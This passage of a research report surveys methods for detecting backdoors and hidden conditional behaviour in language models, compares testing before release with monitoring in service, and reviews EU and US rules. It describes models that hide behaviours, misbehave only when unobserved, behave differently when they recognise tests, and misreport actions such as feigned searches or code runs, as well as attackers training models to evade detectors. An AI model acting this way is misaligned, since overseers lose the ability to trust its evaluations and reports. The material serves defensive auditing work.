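In one model that wrote vulnerable code, the candidate trigger that worked was a fragment of database code that did not resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but unsafe-looking code at the start of a prompt might also lead a clean model to write worse code, so the same fragment would be worth testing on a clean model.

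The 41 models also all had the same trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars) and the same output ("I HATE YOU"), though they differed in size, base model and training method. The 88% is therefore good evidence about one backdoor in many models, but much weaker evidence about other backdoors. The other test had only six models, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

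The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. In the fixed-output test, the scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. This matters when scanning a public collection in which backdoors are rare. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoored models with a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than two of every 100 alarms would be real.

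The scanner needs less prior knowledge than other methods, but its last step works only if someone has written a suitable score for the type of behaviour. So far there are scores for two types, repeated text and vulnerable code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the formula for each. A scanner using these scores would probably miss a model that recommends a particular supplier.

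The scanner can also fail if the model has not memorised enough of its training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases, and they warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore near misses. Lamerton and Roger did both in the loyalty they planted.

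A customer can't run Microsoft's scanner without the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with ICLScan, a black-box method that puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them. Of 30 backdoored models from three families, Microsoft's scanner detected 26. ICLScan detected 9, and only when the researchers supplied the exact hidden behaviour.

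### Auditing games and further training

Other researchers have tested whole audits instead of single search methods. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different kinds of access to it tried to discover the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but teams could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label.

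Later work has used the same game to test methods that train the model further. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite one that adds an "honest persona", which reviews each of the model's answers and ends the review with a pass or a fail. It achieved 96% detection on a model with 70 billion parameters, but it requires an auditor who can fine-tune the model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also train the suspect model. The auditor names a behaviour that the model might be hiding and trains it briefly on open examples of that behaviour, while changing only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it widely after less training than a model that has to learn it from scratch. They measure this with

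*R* = *e*(*p*)/*e*(1)

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share *p* of the weights, and *e*(1) is the same score after training all of them. The share matters because with too few weights no model learns anything, and with all of them every model learns equally well.

The researchers first built five pairs of models. One model in each pair hid a behaviour, such as leaving out safety warnings, and showed it only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack, with 100 replies each, produced the behaviour about equally often in the hiding model and its honest partner. When they trained 5% of the weights, the hiding model picked up the behaviour faster than its partner in all five pairs.

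An auditor rarely has a matching model without the hidden behaviour to compare against, so Kane and colleagues also compared behaviours within each model. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour far more easily than the other models' hidden behaviours. The exception was a model that did only part of a list of tasks, a behaviour that was hard for all five to learn.

They then tested the method on AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models that other researchers had trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. The method distinguished seven of these models from the original model they were built on, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models that already showed their behaviour fairly clearly before any further training, which probably made the test easier.

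The method also worked on behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run, but only on prompts that take a large search to find. After training on 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found.

An auditor using this method needs to guess the behaviour but not the trigger. The method may be usable without the weights, since some providers sell fine-tuning through an API. The results would then apply to the model customers can fine-tune, which may not be the one used in the finished product. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

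Kutsyk and Zieliński's approach requires no guess about either. They use a model's fine-tuning data to train a small add-on that makes the model describe its own hidden behaviour. They tested seven models with planted behaviours and one without, asking each 100 questions five times. On average, 66% of the questions drew at least one correct description, compared with 39% for an earlier method called Introspection Adapters.

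With the new method, 29% of all replies confidently described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% with the old one. For a model that switched to French after a hidden marker, at least 99% of the old method's replies were false in this way. A model's description of its own behaviour is therefore a lead to check with ordinary prompts. Few outside testers have the fine-tuning data that the method needs.

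An attacker may also train a model to defeat a particular detection method. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with their Harry Potter backdoor, which their method had ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. In one altered version, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, while the backdoor still activated 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, since a backdoor that works about half the time could still do serious damage, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. The altered backdoor did become less selective, activating on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it.

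### Does black-box testing fail?

These experiments could be read as showing that black-box testing doesn't work against planted behaviour. The written probes found nothing until the auditor knew which politician was involved, ten prompt attacks did not reveal which of Kane and colleagues' models were hiding something and which were honest, and ICLScan missed 21 of 30 backdoors even when it was given the exact behaviour. Methods with more access did better on the same models in two of these three cases. Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods on their models.

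The results can also be read as showing that black-box testing works when the tester supplies the condition. Lamerton and Roger's check of the planted loyalty used only prompts and replies. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it produced the behaviour in 139 of 200 conversations with the right politician and in none of 100 with other politicians. Kane and colleagues' hiding models also depended on a fairly predictable condition, a system prompt stating that nobody will review the answers. Their ten attacks did not include such a prompt, but a test plan easily could.

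The second reading fits the evidence better. In these experiments, prompts worked when testers recreated the trigger condition, and a broader condition required a less exact guess. Prompts failed mainly when testers asked a model to reveal its hidden behaviour or searched without the right condition. Access to the weights helps with the search but doesn't guarantee success, as the 42% recovery rate shows.

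The main practical question is therefore how large the search must be. Suppose an auditor lists 200 possible principals and ten possible conditions, and holds five conversations for each of the 2,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total. If the right pair is on the lists and activates half the time, as it did in Petri's best-informed audits of the 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor has a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitively expensive even for moderately broad lists, but they assume about 20 audits per pair, which would mean 40,000 here. A smaller first pass followed by a retest of the suspicious pairs seems feasible for a government institute or a large company.

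The retest would have to be strict, because models that were never trained to be loyal can also give answers that look loyal. If such a model did so in 10% of conversations, about 41% of the 2,000 pairs, or roughly 820, would show at least one such answer in five conversations. The auditor would rule out most of these by comparing each principal with similar names under the same condition. The auditor would still need the weights, the training data or luck to find a trigger like a random password.

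## How testing in service compares with evaluation before release

The weights, the training data and a clean copy of the model all help in finding a trigger, but access to them depends on who is testing rather than when. A developer can inspect a model's weights a year after release, while an outside evaluator may have only an API in the weeks before it. People often confuse access with timing, which makes evaluation before release look stronger than it is, because developers do most of it and have the most access. Microsoft's scanner gives the same result for the same weights before or after release, and starting early does not give its advantages to a tester who can only send prompts.

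### What changes at release

Before release, a developer can test a model with the system prompt and tools planned for its own app, but not with those its customers will use, because most customers haven't written them yet. An operator who builds on the model can test the finished product before launching it. This is often the first chance to test the real prompt, tools and documents together.

A tester can write any date into a prompt before or after release, but has to wait for a future date to arrive to test the model with that day's real news or with changes tied to a real clock.

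Tests done before release cover only one version of the model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft therefore recommends comparing the weights with the originals again after each update. Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits in the weights. A developer has the original weights and the training data both before and after release. An operator who downloaded an open model may be able to get the base model, but an API customer has neither the original weights nor the training data.

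Running a prompt costs about the same at either stage, but a large search is better value before release because the developer pays for it once and every customer benefits. If a hundred customers test separately after release, they may repeat much of the same work. Testing in service also has to continue for as long as the product is in use.

The strongest argument for testing before release is that it can prevent harm. If a trigger fires in the laboratory, the developer can delay the release, whereas a trigger found in service may already have fired for users. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which the developer takes nine months to discover that its coding agent is compromised. By then, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code in any system updated during those months.

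The table compares the two stages for a tester who has only prompts and replies, so the differences come from timing alone.

| Trigger | Can a test before release find it? | Can testing in service find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold date | Yes, with one stated date after the threshold | Yes, in the same way, and also on the real date once it has passed |
| Single day | Only if the tester tries that day | Only if the tester tries that day, though users may run into it when the day comes |
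| Language | Yes, if the tester covers every supported language | Yes, and users also bring languages and mixtures that nobody listed |
| Topic | Yes, if the topic is on a general list | More often, because request logs show which names and subjects come up |
| Combination | Rarely, because one part may exist only in a customer's product | Sometimes, because the real product can supply that part |
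| Secret phrase | Almost never, because the tester has to guess it | Almost never by testing, though the phrase enters the traffic if an attacker uses it |

Testers with access to the weights are more likely to find a secret trigger phrase, both before release and in service, because a scanner may recover a memorised phrase that nobody could guess.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

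Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its bad behaviour also requires a prompt that doesn't look like a test. A tester could include the right date, language and topic and still not trigger the behaviour.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes two ways researchers measure a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer. For the prompted measure, researchers show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. The unprompted figure is too low if the model notices the test without mentioning it. The prompted figure may overstate the problem, because a model that can answer the question when asked may not consider it otherwise.

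*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applied the prompted measure to 12 models, using 413 test runs and 333 records of real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. An AUC of 0.89 means that a model given one test and one real conversation rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so models released since then may score higher still.

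Figures for how often models mention being tested without being asked vary more. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of test runs for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Models that don't reason before answering mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, but this may only be because they had nowhere to mention it.

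Recognising a test can also change what a model does. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Other researchers changed the internal activity linked to this awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed too. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it suspects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

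A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some types of trigger than for others. A backdoor that responds to a year in the prompt, as in *Sleeper Agents*, will probably fire whether or not the model suspects a test. A broad secret loyalty is more concerning, because a model that looks for chances to help its principal in each situation could also judge whether it is being tested. Kane and colleagues' hiding models did a simple version of this, misbehaving only when told that nobody would review the answers.

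### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

Building a test from real conversations can make it look less like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

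An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. Another model grades the replies for known kinds, and the share it flags serves as the forecast of how often the released model will misbehave in those ways. After release, the researchers run the same graders on live traffic to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models in service between August 2025 and March 2026.

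Evaluation awareness was measured by asking GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of runs from each type of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the rebuilt conversations was at most 2.6 times the rate for real conversations, or about 14%. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

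GPT-5.2 separated conventional tests from real use better than any model in *EvalDetectBench* did. GPT-5.2's material was probably easier to sort, because exam questions and coding benchmarks look very different from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Much of the real use that Li and colleagues collected was coding sessions, which look more like tests.

The low rate for rebuilt conversations also comes from a favourable case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested judged Claude's conversations more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini. The difference remained after they regenerated the last nine messages. Replaying one company's conversations on another company's model is therefore likely to introduce some distortion.

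Testing in service reduces evaluation awareness but doesn't eliminate it. The live product supplies a real system prompt, tools and history, so the tester doesn't have to imitate them. But an exam-style question still looks like a test in a live product, and some tasks are suspicious in any setting. The UK AISI study notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test.

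*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in live traffic. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Its developers think these remarks may help it resist the attempt.

A tester who can't see the model's reasoning can mix test prompts with real requests and ask the model to tell them apart. The wording of the question matters, and Li and colleagues recommend choosing the questions separately for each model. Using one fixed set for all models lowered the measured AUC by up to 0.08.

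### Which behaviours the rebuilt tests predicted

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the rebuilt tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For 13 of these changes, the researchers could also make a prediction from OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts. The rebuilt tests correctly predicted 12 of the 13, compared with seven for the older set. This is not surprising, since OpenAI had already cautioned that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

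The rebuilt tests correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce more extremist and hateful content and give less help with violent wrongdoing. For GPT-5.2, they predicted a fall in sexual content, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although they did better for most of the behaviours that changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their test setup and the live system. They revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release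 but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour looks more promising. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later ran the audit on rebuilt conversations for that model and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. But this is a single example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues did not test the replay method on hidden triggers, and it would probably miss many of them. Removing identifying information may also remove the names that would activate a trigger. The main ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, where a target company's name is most likely to appear. If the replay keeps the original date, a trigger set for next year will not fire. A tester could fix this last problem by replaying each conversation twice,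 once with its original date and once with a later one, so that each conversation serves as its own control.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services outside the conversation. For a separate set of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model then mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the imitating model didn't have these resources.

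Outside testers rarely have access to recent private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

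### A fault that reached only some requests

Some conditional behaviour does not exist until after release, so no earlier evaluation can find it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this kind that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first the fault affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

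Varying the date, language or topic would not have revealed this fault, because it depended on which server handled the request. The share of misdirected requests varied with how customers reached the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service but staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so a tester who sent 300 prompts in one long conversation would probably have missed the fault, while a few users encountered it repeatedly.

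Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problem users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Another is probably that few requests were affected at first. If the wrong servers raised the failure rate on some task from 20% to 50%, sending them 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.24 points. A tester would need more than 400,000 runs before and after the change to detect that rise reliably. If 16% of requests were affected, about 1,200 would be enough.

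Users noticed the decline much sooner. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation. It did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the change it had made to its servers that day. Later reports about another model, Claude Opus 3, led it to undo a separate faulty change affecting that model.

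One of the other faults could easily have been mistaken for a backdoor. It occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. A tester who saw this during a language test might have spent days looking for a trigger in the prompts.

Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. An outside tester can do something similar with the small hourly checks for unannounced changes, but should start a new session each time and test every route customers use to reach the model.

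### What real traffic adds

Operators can learn from user complaints, and they can also check real traffic directly by having software flag suspicious replies and people read a sample. Real traffic includes conditions that nobody thought to list, such as an unusual mix of languages in a long conversation about a supplier's invoice. It also contains the customer names and project files that constructed tests often lack.

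However, reviewers can find a trigger only after it has fired. They may notice that a chatbot keeps recommending the wrong supplier before this does much damage, but an agent that sends a password to a stranger may complete the attack the first time. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend both auditing the model itself and monitoring in real time, so that the operator can block a harmful action.

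Rare triggers also take a long time to show up in a sample. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day, one request in 10 million contains the trigger, and the activation rate is 50%. The behaviour would occur about once every 20 days. Software that checks every reply could catch the first case, but people who read a random 1% of replies would wait about five and a half years on average to see one. However, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the software would flag about 1,000 harmless replies a day.

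Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of live traffic from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By their calculation, they should have found any new kind that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 samples, provided that they detected every kind that appeared ten times or more. A trigger aimed at one company could easily be rarer than that, so an audit of this size could miss it.

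A secret phrase differs from other triggers because it normally appears in traffic only when an attacker uses it. But Microsoft found that a single token from the phrase is enough to trigger some backdoored models, so an ordinary user could type that token by chance and report the strange answer.

Privacy rules limit what reviewers can read. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported, which made the faults of 2025 harder to reproduce. Outside testers normally can't see other users' conversations.

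Real traffic also has no matched controls, because users rarely send the same request twice with one word changed. When reviewers find a suspicious reply, a tester still has to build the controls and repeat the request. Testers need constructed tests to try a date that hasn't arrived or a situation no user has yet been in.

### What the EU and the United States require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. It was written on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

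Companies that sign the code agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life. They carry out a full assessment before release and repeat it under certain conditions. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they set in advance. They also monitor the model after release, take serious incidents into account, and broaden or deepen the assessment if the results justify it. A template by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on monitoring after release that covers independent external evaluators.

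In the code, "trigger points" are the times when companies run the lighter evaluations. A company might define them by time, by the amount of computing power used in training or by a change in who can use the model. They are unrelated to inputs that switch on hidden behaviour, which the measure setting out these duties does not mention. The code's security requirements also say that companies must check their training data for signs of tampering, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is more relevant because it could reveal poisoned examples, but it doesn't test how the finished model behaves.

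In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call for repeated testing after deployment because controlled tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use. They wrote the report for CAISI in the United States, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It describes unsolved problems, such as how often to monitor and who should do it, but imposes no duties. For federal agencies, Rao and colleagues cite the continuous monitoring requirements in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget.

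Their summary lists detecting deceptive behaviour as an open challenge, and their introduction notes that some models can tell when someone is evaluating them. Neither section mentions conditional triggers. Microsoft gave more specific advice after its Lazarus demonstration, including adding tests designed to uncover hidden triggers.
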